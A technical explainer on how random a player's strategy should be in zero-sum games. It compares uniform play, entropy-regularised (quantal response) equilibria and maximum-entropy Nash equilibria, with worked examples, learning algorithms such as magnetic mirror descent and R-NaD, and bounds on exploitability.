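# The robustness of maximum-entropy and entropy-regularised strategies in adversarial games

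## What does it mean for a strategy to be robust in a zero-sum game?

In a zero-sum game, such as two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. A predictable player does badly in most such games because the opponent can prepare for the next move, so good players often choose their moves at random, with carefully chosen odds. Security agencies randomise for the same reason. *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2022) describes ARMOR, a program that went into service at Los Angeles International Airport in 2007 and draws up random schedules for the checkpoints on the roads into the airport.

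Game theory's standard answer to how random a player should be is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. These strategies often give actions unequal probabilities. Another approach, now common in machine learning, rewards a player for randomness itself, which makes the probabilities more even. This is done partly in the hope that a less predictable player is safer. Whether this is true depends on what "safer" means and on which strategy is meant, since "maximum entropy" can refer to at least three.

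### A game with two actions each

In a matrix game, both players choose an action at the same time. A table gives the row player's payoff, and the column player receives the negative of that amount. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, solves the following case, which is small enough to work through by hand.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | −1 |
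| **Row 2** | −1 | 1 |

The row player wants the two choices to match, and would most like them to match on the first action. The column player wants them to differ. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and here a single number describes one: p is the probability of row 1, and q the probability of column 1. For a general payoff table A and mixed strategies x and y, the row player's expected payoff is

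u(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ Aᵢⱼ yⱼ

which in this game comes to 5pq − 2p − 2q + 1.

Now suppose the column player knows p but not which row the random draw will produce. Column 1 gives the row player 3p − 1 on average, and column 2 gives 1 − 2p. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a known strategy, so the column player picks the column with the smaller amount. Mixing the columns would average the two amounts, so a best response never needs to be random, even in games where the equilibrium has to be.

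The row player can therefore count on the smaller of 3p − 1 and 1 − 2p. As p rises the one grows and the other shrinks, and they meet at p = 0.4, where both equal 0.2. No other choice of p guarantees as much. From the other side of the table the arithmetic is the same: by playing column 1 with probability 0.4, the column player holds the row player to 0.2 whatever the row player does. The two figures agree in every finite two-player zero-sum game, as John von Neumann proved in 1928:

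v = maxₓ min_y u(x, y) = min_y maxₓ u(x, y)

This number v is the game value. The game's only Nash equilibrium is p = 0.4, q = 0.4.

### What a best-responding opponent can gain

Exploitability is how far a strategy's payoff against a best response falls short of the game value. For the row player,

exploitability(x) = v − min_y u(x, y)

and for the column player it is maxₓ u(x, y) − v. In the example the row player's exploitability is 3(0.4 − p) if p is below 0.4 and 2(p − 0.4) if p is above it, so leaning too far towards row 2 costs half as much again as leaning equally far towards row 1. The uniform strategy, p = 0.5, guarantees 0. Its exploitability is 0.2, the entire value of the game.

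Adding the two players' exploitabilities gives the gap of a pair of strategies:

gap(x, y) = maxₓ′ u(x′, y) − min_y′ u(x, y′)

If both players choose uniformly, the row player could switch to row 1 and expect 0.5, while the column player could switch to column 2 and hold the row player to 0, so the gap is 0.5. The game value cancels out of the formula, which helps in practice because finding that value is in general as hard as finding an optimal strategy, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues point out in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020).

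Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Timbers and colleagues call the sum NashConv and reserve "exploitability" for half of it. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) uses "exploitability" for the sum, as does *ApproxED* (2023), which also uses the term "duality gap". Two papers can therefore report exploitabilities for the same strategies that differ by a factor of two. It is safest to use "exploitability" for one player's strategy and "duality gap" for a pair of strategies.

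### Putting a number on randomness

The usual measure of how random a distribution is comes from Claude Shannon. Entropy is the average of minus the log probability,

H(x) = −Σᵢ xᵢ ln xᵢ

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero for a player who always does the same thing, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, for a player who spreads the probability evenly over n actions. Its close relative, the KL divergence, measures how far a distribution x lies from another distribution r:

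KL(x ‖ r) = Σᵢ xᵢ ln(xᵢ / rᵢ)

When r is the uniform distribution over the n actions, H(x) = ln n − KL(x ‖ r), so raising the entropy of x is the same as moving x closer to r in KL divergence. Some methods use a different reference policy for r, and regularisation then pulls the strategy towards that policy instead.

| Probability of row 1 | Against column 1 | Against column 2 | Guarantee | Exploitability | Entropy (nats) |
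|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.673 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.673 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1.2 | 0 |

Entropy and exploitability are related in this game, but only loosely. The two predictable strategies are by far the most exploitable. However, p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 are equally random, and one is the equilibrium while the other gives up twice the value of the game. Moving from the equilibrium to uniform play adds only 0.02 nats of entropy but reduces the row player's guaranteed payoff from the value of the game to zero. Entropy does not depend on the payoffs, so any claim that randomness makes a player safe must also rely on some fact about the payoffs or the opponent.

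In larger games uniform play can be much worse than this. Timbers and colleagues computed the gap for some deliberately poor strategies in two-player no-limit poker with a restricted set of bets. Folding every hand has a gap of 1.50 big blinds per game (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), while choosing uniformly among the legal actions has a gap of 8.80. A player who always folds loses only the forced bets, whereas a random player also bets on hopeless hands.

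### Three strategies with one name

The uniform strategy is the most literal reading of "maximum entropy". It puts equal probability on every action, and a player can use it without knowing any of the payoffs.

An entropy-regularised equilibrium is the equilibrium of an altered game, in which each player receives the usual payoff plus τ times the entropy of its own strategy. The weight τ is called the temperature. Economists call this the logit quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995 as a model of people who make mistakes, but make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The probability of each action grows exponentially with its payoff divided by τ. A very high temperature gives uniform play, and as the temperature falls towards zero the strategies approach a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Garrido-Merchán calculates that in the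 two-by-two game, the row player chooses row 1 with probability 0.489 at τ = 1, which guarantees an expected payoff of about 0.02. At τ = 0.05 the probability is 0.404, and the guarantee is about 0.19.

The maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium involves no entropy bonus. It is the most random of a game's Nash equilibria, all of which have the same value. In the two-by-two game it is p = 0.4, the only equilibrium. Suppose we add a third row that gives the row player 0.2 against either column, as Leal does to build test games. The row player can now put any share of its probability on the new row and still secure 0.2, so long as it splits the rest between rows 1 and 2 in the ratio 0.4 to 0.6. The most random of these strategies has probabilities of about 0.265, 0.397 and 0.338. The uniform strategy over three rows has similar probabilities but guarantees only 0.067.

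There is always exactly one maximum-entropy equilibrium. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proves this by showing that any mixture of a player's equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium strategy, so these strategies form a convex set, and that any equilibrium strategy of one player pairs with any equilibrium strategy of the other. Entropy is strictly concave, so it has a single maximum on that set.

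*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a further reason to distinguish the maximum-entropy equilibrium from uniform play, which is that duplicating an action can make uniform play exploitable. In its example, agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the maximum-entropy equilibrium puts a third on each. When an exact copy of C is added, the equilibrium keeps a third on A and a third on B, and splits the remaining third equally between C and its copy. Uniform play instead puts half its weight on C and its copy, so an opponent who always picks B gains 1.15 on average, on a scale where a single win is worth 4.6.

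### Where the equilibrium guarantee runs out

A Nash strategy has zero exploitability by definition, and exploitability cannot be negative, so no strategy can do better on that measure in a game that the player knows and has solved. The maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium only ties with the other Nash equilibria. Uniform play and entropy-regularised play tie with them only in games where they are also Nash strategies. Anyone who recommends extra randomness therefore has to question an assumption behind this guarantee, and there are four good candidates.

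One assumption is that the player has the payoffs right. Li and colleagues list unknown payoffs among the common features of real adversarial problems. Suppose the row player believes that row 1 against column 1 is worth 2 when it is really worth 1. The best strategy in the true game is uniform and guarantees 0, while p = 0.4, which is optimal for the mistaken payoff, guarantees only −0.2. The reverse mistake loses the same amount, since a player who believes the payoff is 1 when it is 2 will play uniformly and forgo 0.2. Payoff errors therefore justify more random play only if there is some reason to expect one kind of error more than the other.

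Balduzzi and colleagues prove that in a symmetric zero-sum game, if each payoff is wrong by at most ε, a Nash strategy for the mistaken game loses at most ε in the true one. The strategy itself can change much more than its payoff. In one of their examples with three actions, a tiny change in the payoffs moves the equilibrium from an even split between two actions to always playing one of them.

A player's plan may also leak. The usual analysis assumes that the opponent knows the probability of each plan but not which one is drawn. Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, argue that this assumption often fails in the field, where poachers watch some of the rangers' movements before choosing where to strike. In their illustration, two rangers cover four areas over a morning, a noon and an afternoon shift, choosing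 at random among just three patrol plans. A poacher who checks one area in the morning can always identify an area that will be unguarded in the afternoon. Xu and colleagues propose keeping each area's probability of protection the same and using the most random mixture of plans that achieves it, so that one sighting reveals less. This requires many mixtures that are equally good when nothing leaks. The two-by-two game offers no such choice, and randomness doesn't help there because a column player who sees the row player's draw can impose a payoff of −1 at every value of p.

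An equilibrium strategy can earn much less than the best response against an opponent who plays badly. Against someone who always chooses column 1, it earns 0.2, while the uniform strategy earns 0.5 and the best response earns 2. Against someone who always chooses column 2, the equilibrium strategy still earns 0.2, but uniform play earns 0. An equilibrium player may forgo up to maxₓ u(x, y) − v, which is the opponent's own exploitability. A player who wants some of that gain has to accept risk, and *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) measures this trade-off in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game common in research. Li and Huang computed a reply to one strongly flawed opponent, assuming that the opponent would follow a predicted pattern half of the time and play freely otherwise. The reply captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of the best response's exploitability.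 This targeted departure from equilibrium needs a model of the opponent, whereas randomness alone could at most offer a hedge to a player without one.

Finally, the player may have only an approximate equilibrium. A solver that returned p = 0.45 for the two-by-two game would guarantee only half the value, though any answer between one third and one half still beats uniform play. In large games nobody can check how far off the answer is. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, for example, has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, by the count that Timbers and colleagues cite, which is too many to compute an exact best response. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, therefore protect the approximate strategy's own worst-case payoff instead of the game value, which that strategy does not secure.

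Worst-case performance can also be too blunt a measure for players of this kind. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one losing line has the same exploitability as a program that resigns every game. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the flaw. A player could be robust in that sense and still be highly exploitable.

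## How does an entropy bonus change the equilibrium?

With an entropy bonus for each player, the game with payoff table A becomes

maxₓ min_y [ xᵀAy + τH(x) − τH(y) ]

Here xᵀAy is the expected payoff u(x, y) in matrix notation. Most papers write the same expression as μᵀQν + τH(μ) − τH(ν), with μ, ν and Q in place of x, y and A. The column player wants the total to be small, so the minus sign in front of H(y) rewards it for randomising. Each player's bonus also counts as a loss for the other, which keeps the game zero-sum. This loss doesn't affect either player's choices, because neither controls the other's entropy.

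### The softmax reply

Hold the column player's strategy fixed and let gᵢ be the expected payoff of row i against it. The row player then wants to maximise Σᵢ xᵢgᵢ + τH(x). Consider the distribution

sᵢ = exp(gᵢ/τ) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ exp(gⱼ/τ)

whose usual name is the softmax. Taking logarithms gives gᵢ = τ ln sᵢ + τ ln Z, and putting this into the row player's objective turns it into

τ ln Z − τ KL(x ‖ s)

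The row player cannot change the first term. The KL divergence is zero when x equals s and positive otherwise, so s is the unique best reply. By the same argument, the column player's best reply has probabilities proportional to exp(−cⱼ/τ), where cⱼ is the average payoff column j gives the row player. In an equilibrium of the regularised game, each strategy is the softmax reply to the other.

Since an exponential is never zero, every action has positive probability, including actions that lose against everything. This happens because entropy rises very steeply when a probability is near zero. Moving a small probability δ onto an unused action changes the expected payoff by an amount proportional to δ but adds roughly δ ln(1/δ) to the entropy, so for small enough δ the entropy bonus outweighs any loss in payoff.

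The regularised equilibrium is also unique. At least one exists, because the objective is concave in x and convex in y and von Neumann's theorem extends to such games. If there were two with different strategies for the row player, both strategies would be best replies to the same y, because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable here too. But each y has only one softmax reply. The game with a third row whose payoff is always 0.2 therefore has a line of Nash equilibria but a single regularised equilibrium at each positive temperature. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, Ma (2026) proves existence, uniqueness and positive probabilities for many-player games as well, if each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from pairwise contests and all the players' payoffs add up to zero.

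The effect of a temperature τ depends on the size of the payoffs A, because the formulas contain only the ratio A/τ. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) show in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that this is an obstacle to inferring payoffs from observed play, because a careful player in a low-stakes game behaves exactly like a careless player in a high-stakes one. Their method has to assume the overall scale of the payoffs before it can estimate the temperature.

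### From uniform play to a Nash equilibrium

In the two-by-two game, where p and q are the probabilities of row 1 and column 1, row 1 earns 5q − 2 more than row 2, and column 1 costs the column player 5p − 2 more than column 2. The softmax conditions become

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (5q − 2)/τ and ln(q/(1 − q)) = (2 − 5p)/τ

Solving these numerically at different temperatures gives the path from uniform play to the Nash equilibrium.

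| Temperature τ | Probability of row 1 | Probability of column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.511 | 0.486 |
| 3 | 0.521 | 0.450 |
| 1.23 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 0.380 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 |
| 0.05 | 0.404 | 0.396 |
| towards 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

As the temperature falls from infinity, the row player's probability of playing row 1 first rises from 0.5, away from its equilibrium value of 0.4. Against a column player who is still close to uniform, row 1 earns about 0.5 and row 2 about 0, so even a small weight on payoffs favours row 1. The probability starts to fall only once the column player has shifted far enough towards column 2. Above a temperature of about 1.23, the row player's regularised strategy is further from equilibrium than the uniform strategy and slightly more exploitable.

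When the temperature τ is small, p ≈ 0.4 + 0.08τ and q ≈ 0.4 − 0.08τ, so both reach the Nash value of 0.4 only in the limit τ → 0. At the Nash equilibrium, both rows have the same expected payoff, but the row player must choose row 2 more often. A softmax player does this only if row 2 has the higher expected payoff. The column player's probability q must therefore be slightly below 0.4, which gives row 2 that advantage. The same reasoning applied to the column player puts p slightly above 0.4.

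### A model of people who make mistakes

The softmax formula came into game theory from psychology. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace it to experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was more intense. People usually answered correctly when the difference was large and almost at random when it was small. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the chance of choosing an option is its intensity divided by the sum of all the intensities. This rule fails for payoffs, which can be negative. Adding the same constant to every payoff also changes its predictions, although it makes no strategic difference. Replacing payoffs with their exponentials removes both problems.

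McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended the idea from single choices to games. Their players make mistakes and expect everyone else to make them in the same way. In equilibrium, the choice probabilities that players expect from each other are the ones they actually produce. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists, and that in the softmax version it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink, though which one it approaches when there are several is a separate question. They then fitted the model to data from laboratory experiments. Such a model was needed because Nash equilibrium can predict behaviour poorly. Goeree and colleagues give the example of the centipede game, which is not zero-sum. Every Nash equilibrium of that game has the first player ending it at once, but fewer than 10% of experimental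 subjects do so.

In the economists' version of the model, players care only about their payoffs, but they see each payoff with a random error and choose whichever action looks best. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale τ, the choice probabilities are exactly the softmax. The same strategy can therefore describe either a player who mixes deliberately or one who misjudges payoffs.

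Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok objected in 2008 that the theory in its most general form can explain any behaviour in any game, and so predicts nothing. Goeree and colleagues reply that this requires errors that differ systematically between actions. If the errors are independent and identically distributed, a player with two actions must choose the better one at least half the time. Even without the softmax, this restricts the two-by-two game to two regions. In the first, p lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and q is at most 0.4. In the second, p is at least 0.5 and q lies between 0.4 and 0.5. Together they cover only 9% of all strategy pairs. The temperature path starts in the second region and crosses into the first at their common corner, where p = 0.5 and q = 0.4.

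### Why learning without a bonus goes in circles

Computer scientists adopted the entropy bonus for another reason, to make learning settle down. Suppose both players start near uniform in the two-by-two game without the bonus, and each gradually raises the probability of whichever action is currently earning more. Row 1 does better against uniform columns, so p rises. Column 1 then becomes worse for the column player, so q falls. Once q is below 0.4, row 2 does better and p starts to fall. Once p is below 0.4, q rises again, and the players keep circling the equilibrium.

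A short calculation shows that they never get any closer. Let x* and y* be the equilibrium strategies, and let each action's probability grow at a rate equal to its payoff minus the player's current average, a process known as the replicator dynamics. KL(x* ‖ x) then changes at the rate u(x, y) − u(x*, y), and KL(y* ‖ y) at the rate u(x, y*) − u(x, y). Their sum, which measures the pair's distance from equilibrium, changes at the rate

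u(x, y*) − u(x*, y)

If the equilibrium uses every action, each equilibrium strategy leaves the opponent indifferent, so both terms equal the game value and the distance stays constant. With finite step sizes, the players typically overshoot and spiral outwards.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that this cycling is general, in the sense that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The "regularised learning" in the title differs from adding an entropy bonus. In regularised learning, each player totals what every action would have earned so far and chooses the strategy that maximises this total minus a penalty, often negative entropy. The penalty matters less as the totals grow. An entropy bonus in the payoffs applies afresh in every round, and this difference breaks the cycle.

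The average of the strategies over time does approach a Nash equilibrium, and researchers relied on this for decades. In large games, however, a neural network represents the strategy, and Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) note in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that such networks are hard to average. It would be more useful if the last iterate, the strategy that the players hold at the end of learning, were itself close to equilibrium.

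### How fast regularised learning converges

The same calculation for the regularised game gives a different answer. If x* and y* are now the regularised equilibrium, the payoff terms cancel and the total distance D = KL(x* ‖ x) + KL(y* ‖ y) changes at the rate

−τ [ KL(x* ‖ x) + KL(x ‖ x*) + KL(y* ‖ y) + KL(y ‖ y*) ]

which is at most −τD. The distance shrinks at least as fast as exp(−τt). Perolat and colleagues proved this exponential convergence in 2020 for games with a sequence of moves and hidden information. A high temperature brings the players quickly to a point some way from the Nash equilibrium, while a low temperature takes them slowly to one nearby. In experiments on Leduc hold'em, Perolat and colleagues lowered the temperature gradually from 1 and got the smallest gap, 0.10, by stopping at 0.05. At lower final temperatures the learning sometimes diverged.

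Continuous time is an idealisation, and a real algorithm takes steps. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, analysed two algorithms that compensate for this by looking ahead. At each step a player first makes a trial update to predict where both strategies are going, and then makes the real update from the old position using the predicted payoffs. A player needs to know only what each of its own actions would earn on average, and never sees the opponent's strategy or the full payoff table. After t steps the distance to the regularised equilibrium satisfies

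Dₜ ≤ (1 − ητ)ᵗ D₀

where η is the step size. One of the algorithms allows η to be as large as 1/(τ + 2M), where M is the largest absolute payoff. If the players start from uniform strategies, D₀ is at most ln m + ln n for a game with m rows and n columns, so the number of actions hardly affects the running time. In the two-by-two game, the bound guarantees a distance of one millionth after about 64 steps at τ = 1 and about 570 steps at τ = 0.1.

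Cen and colleagues also used this to find a Nash equilibrium. To reach a gap of ε in the original game, they set τ = ε / (4(ln m + ln n)), and the number of steps then grows in proportion to M/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. Unlike earlier last-iterate results for the same look-ahead method without a bonus, this result does not require the game to have only one Nash equilibrium. Ma gets the same dependence on ε for many-player games with a fixed number of stages.

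One of their algorithms also protects a player against an opponent who follows no particular rule. Over T rounds of the regularised game, its regret (the shortfall against the best fixed strategy in hindsight) grows only like ln T. In the original game, with τ chosen to suit T, the regret grows like √(T ln T), so the average regret per round tends to zero. Earlier versions had to mix in some uniform play to achieve this, which the entropy bonus makes unnecessary.

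Some learning dynamics avoid cycling without an entropy bonus. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) uses the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, which increase the probability only of actions that earn more than the current average. It obtains last-iterate convergence to the original game's equilibrium without regularisation. In its comparison, these dynamics stayed closer to the equilibrium than regularised replicator dynamics, which oscillated widely.

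### Magnetic mirror descent

*A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria...* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) proposed a simpler algorithm without the trial update. It is called magnetic mirror descent because a fixed reference policy r, the magnet, attracts the strategy throughout. Both players repeat the following steps at the same time.

1. Compute gₜ(i), the expected payoff of each action i against the opponent's current strategy.
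2. Choose the strategy x that maximises Σᵢ xᵢ gₜ(i) − τ KL(x ‖ r) − (1/η) KL(x ‖ xₜ).
3. Use the result as xₜ₊₁ and start again.

The term with τ pulls the strategy towards the reference, and the term with 1/η stops it from moving too far in one step. The maximisation has an exact solution, which is easiest to read in logarithms:

ln xₜ₊₁(i) = [ ln xₜ(i) + ητ ln r(i) + η gₜ(i) ] / (1 + ητ) + constant

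The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. When the strategy stops changing, the formula reduces to x(i) proportional to r(i) exp(g(i)/τ). With a uniform reference, this is the softmax condition again. In the two-by-two game with τ = 1 and η = 0.25, strategies that start uniform move to (0.525, 0.475) after one step and (0.539, 0.449) after two, then curve back to the equilibrium at (0.489, 0.391).

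Sokota and colleagues proved that each step multiplies the distance by at most 1/(1 + ητ), provided η is no larger than τ/M². This condition severely limits the step size at low temperatures. For the two-by-two game at τ = 1, their guarantee matches Cen and colleagues', at about 64 steps to reach a distance of one millionth. At τ = 0.1 it is about 5,700 steps, ten times as many as Cen and colleagues'. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual runs can be faster.

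The proof also covers extensive-form games, but only if the players represent their strategies as probabilities of whole sequences of moves. Learning programs usually choose a separate distribution at each decision and add an entropy bonus there. The resulting equilibrium, called the agent quantal response equilibrium, generally differs from the one in the proof. When Sokota and colleagues ran the algorithm in this form on four small games, including two versions of poker, it converged every time, although no theorem guarantees this.

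However, with a fixed reference and a positive temperature, the algorithm converges to a regularised equilibrium, so its exploitability never falls to zero, as *NashDreamer* (2026) points out. Sokota and colleagues tried two remedies, lowering the temperature over time and letting the reference trail behind the current strategy. Both produced last iterates about as good as or better than those of counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method for solving poker, but CFR+, an improved version of that method, still did best. According to *NashDreamer*, neither remedy has a known convergence proof.

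### Resetting the reference

Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) moves the reference in a more orderly way, and an idealised version of it has a proof. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes R-NaD as three steps.

1. Change the payoffs. When the players choose row i and column j, the row player receives Aᵢⱼ − τ ln(xᵢ/rᵢ) + τ ln(yⱼ/r′ⱼ), where r and r′ are the two players' reference policies, and the column player receives the negative of this. On average it subtracts τ KL(x ‖ r) from the row player's payoff and adds τ KL(y ‖ r′).
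2. Let both players learn in the changed game, by replicator dynamics or something similar, until they settle at its unique equilibrium.
3. Make that equilibrium the new reference and go back to the first step.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and the equilibrium is an even split. They start from a bad reference, in which both players show heads with probability 0.999, and set τ = 0.2. After the first round of learning, the probability of heads settles at 0.896 for one player and 0.263 for the other, still far from even. From there the same equations give about 0.47 and 0.39 after the second round, and 0.48 and 0.50 after the third.

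The strategies can approach the Nash equilibrium without lowering the temperature. If the two-by-two game starts from a uniform reference and τ stays at 1, the row probabilities in successive rounds are 0.489, 0.432, 0.390, 0.379 and 0.387. An ordinary entropy bonus would keep the row player at 0.489. The row probability overshoots its equilibrium value of 0.4, but the distance from the Nash equilibrium, summed over both players, falls every round: 0.016, 0.007, 0.003, 0.001 and 0.0005. The pull towards the reference weakens even though τ is fixed, because the penalty is almost zero for a strategy already close to its reference.

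In 2020, Perolat and colleagues showed that this distance falls in each round by at least the KL divergence between the new strategies and the old. The theorem applies when every Nash equilibrium gives every action positive probability. They conjectured that it also holds without this condition, which most sizeable games violate because they contain moves that no good player would make. The proof also assumes that the players solve each changed game exactly before the reference is reset, whereas practical programs reset it after a fixed number of learning steps.

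*The Curvature Shadow* (2026) describes R-NaD as magnetic mirror descent with a moving reference. This is accurate for a matrix game solved exactly in each round, because both methods have the same fixed point for a given reference. But R-NaD puts the penalty in the payoffs, while magnetic mirror descent puts it in the update, so R-NaD can use any learning algorithm for its second step. *NashPG* (2025) replaced R-NaD's usual learning rule with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and found large improvements in the bigger games it tested.

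In practice, some of the bonus's side effects remain despite the resets. DeepNash, the Stratego program that Perolat and colleagues trained with R-NaD, still made occasional blunders because its softmax output gave a little probability to every legal move. To address this, they added a training stage that removes very small probabilities, and they filtered out further unlikely moves during play.

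## How much can a best-responding opponent gain against an entropy-regularised strategy?

A softmax leaves small probabilities on bad actions, which caused DeepNash's occasional blunders. A best-responding opponent can exploit these probabilities, but we can bound the gain with a short argument.

### A bound on the gap

Let x and y be the regularised equilibrium of a game with m rows and n columns at temperature τ. Once the bonus counts, x is the row player's best reply to y, so any other strategy x′ satisfies

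u(x′, y) + τH(x′) ≤ u(x, y) + τH(x)

Entropy is never negative, so switching to x′ raises the row player's ordinary payoff by at most τH(x). By the same argument, the column player gains at most τH(y) from switching. Adding the two limits gives

gap(x, y) ≤ τ[H(x) + H(y)] ≤ τ(ln m + ln n)

A player passes over a higher-payoff action only to gain the entropy bonus, which is at most τ ln m for the row player and τ ln n for the column player. Each player's exploitability is also at most the whole gap.

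In the two-by-two game, the actual gap is about 0.20 at τ = 1 and 0.03 at τ = 0.1. The bound gives 1.39 and 0.14, which is several times the actual gap.

Error in solving the regularised game adds to the gap. If the gap with the bonuses included is δ, the ordinary gap is at most δ + τ[H(x) + H(y)]. Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, prove a similar result for any number of players, in games that need not be zero-sum. Any one player can then gain at most τ times the logarithm of the product of all the players' action counts, plus a term for the solving error.

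This is why Cen and colleagues set the temperature in proportion to the gap they wanted. Su, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2025), in *Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games*, do the same in games where players choose quantum states instead of probabilities. They also distinguish the gap from the distance to the nearest Nash equilibrium. In an ordinary finite zero-sum game, that distance is at most a constant times the gap, but the constant depends on the game. If two actions differ in payoff by only 0.001, a player can choose the wrong one every time and still have an exploitability of 0.001.

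### The exact gain

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, replace the inequality with an equation. In a softmax strategy, each action's expected payoff is gᵢ = τ ln xᵢ + a constant, so the best action is simply the one that the player already chooses most often. Let x_max be its probability. Subtracting the average payoff from the best one gives the gain from switching:

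gain = τ[ln x_max + H(x)]

This is smaller than the bound τH(x) by τ ln(1/x_max), so the bound is loosest when the player spreads its probability widely. For a uniform strategy, the two terms cancel and the gain is zero.

At τ = 1 in the two-by-two game, the row player's most likely action has probability 0.511 and the column player's has probability 0.609. The formula gives gains of 0.022 for the row player and 0.173 for the column player, for a total gap of 0.195. As the temperature falls towards zero, the gap approaches 0.32τ, compared with a bound of 1.39τ.

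The formula still holds if the players have different temperatures. Hussain and colleagues use this result to choose temperatures during learning. They repeatedly lower the temperature of whichever player currently has the most to gain from switching strategies, and stop when learning no longer converges. In 500 randomly generated games with 15 players and two actions each, this method reduced the players' total gain from switching.

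### One good action among many

The bound has the right order of magnitude, and a very simple game shows it. Suppose the row player has m actions, one of which earns Δ more than each of the others whatever the column player does. The softmax gives the good action exp(Δ/τ) times the probability of any single bad one, so the average loss is

loss = Δ(m − 1) / (exp(Δ/τ) + m − 1)

When Δ = τ ln m, the good action is m times as likely as any single bad action. There are m − 1 bad actions, so the player chooses a bad one about half the time and loses about half of τ ln m on average. Any upper bound that holds for every game must therefore be at least about half of τ ln m.

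The next table gives the loss when the good action is worth Δ = 1 more than the rest.

| Temperature τ | 10 actions | 1,000 actions | 1,000,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.043 | 0.978 |
| 0.2 | 0.057 | 0.871 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.549 | 0.993 | 1.000 |

With 1,000 actions, doubling the temperature from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the loss from 4% of the stake to 87%. The loss passes half of the stake at τ = Δ/ln(m − 1), where m is the number of actions. This threshold is 0.46 for ten actions, 0.14 for a thousand and 0.07 for a million. A temperature that causes little loss in a small game can therefore cause a large loss in a game with the same payoffs but more actions.

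The appendix of *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* proves that the exact formula gives the largest gain when one action is better than the rest and the rest are equally good. For a player with n actions, this gain is τW((n − 1)/e), where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of w ↦ w·eʷ. It occurs when the better action's advantage is Δ = τ(1 + W((n − 1)/e)).

| Number of actions | Largest possible gain | Simple bound |
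|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28τ | 0.69τ |
| 10 | 1.10τ | 2.30τ |
| 100 | 2.63τ | 4.61τ |
| 1,000 | 4.42τ | 6.91τ |
| 1,000,000 | 10.47τ | 13.82τ |

The simple bound thus becomes more accurate as the number of actions grows, with the ratio slowly approaching one. Both players can be in their worst case at the same time, as in a game where the row player receives aᵢ − bⱼ. Each player's choice affects the payoff separately there, so each faces its own problem of finding one good action. The largest possible gap in a two-by-two game is therefore 0.56τ.

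Nguyen, Iverson and colleagues (2026), in *Tight rates of approximation of mixed Nash equilibria by entropy regularization*, find the same rate by a similar method. They reduce the worst-case gap, which they call the Nikaido–Isoda error, to the sum of two independent single-player problems. For finite games, they prove upper and lower bounds on this gap that are both of order τ(ln m + ln n).

This result describes the worst game at each temperature τ. In a fixed game with one good action, whose advantage is Δ, the loss shrinks roughly like exp(−Δ/τ) as τ falls, much faster than in proportion to τ. The worst game changes as the temperature falls, because the advantage that causes the largest loss also shrinks.

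### The opponent's actions count too

The bound on the gap contains both ln m and ln n, and a player with very few actions can be hurt by the opponent having many. Suppose the row player can either play safe, for a payoff of 0, or gamble. The gamble pays 0.5 unless the column player picks one particular column out of 1,000, when it loses 1. The column player can always pick that column, so the value of the game is 0 and the row player should never gamble.

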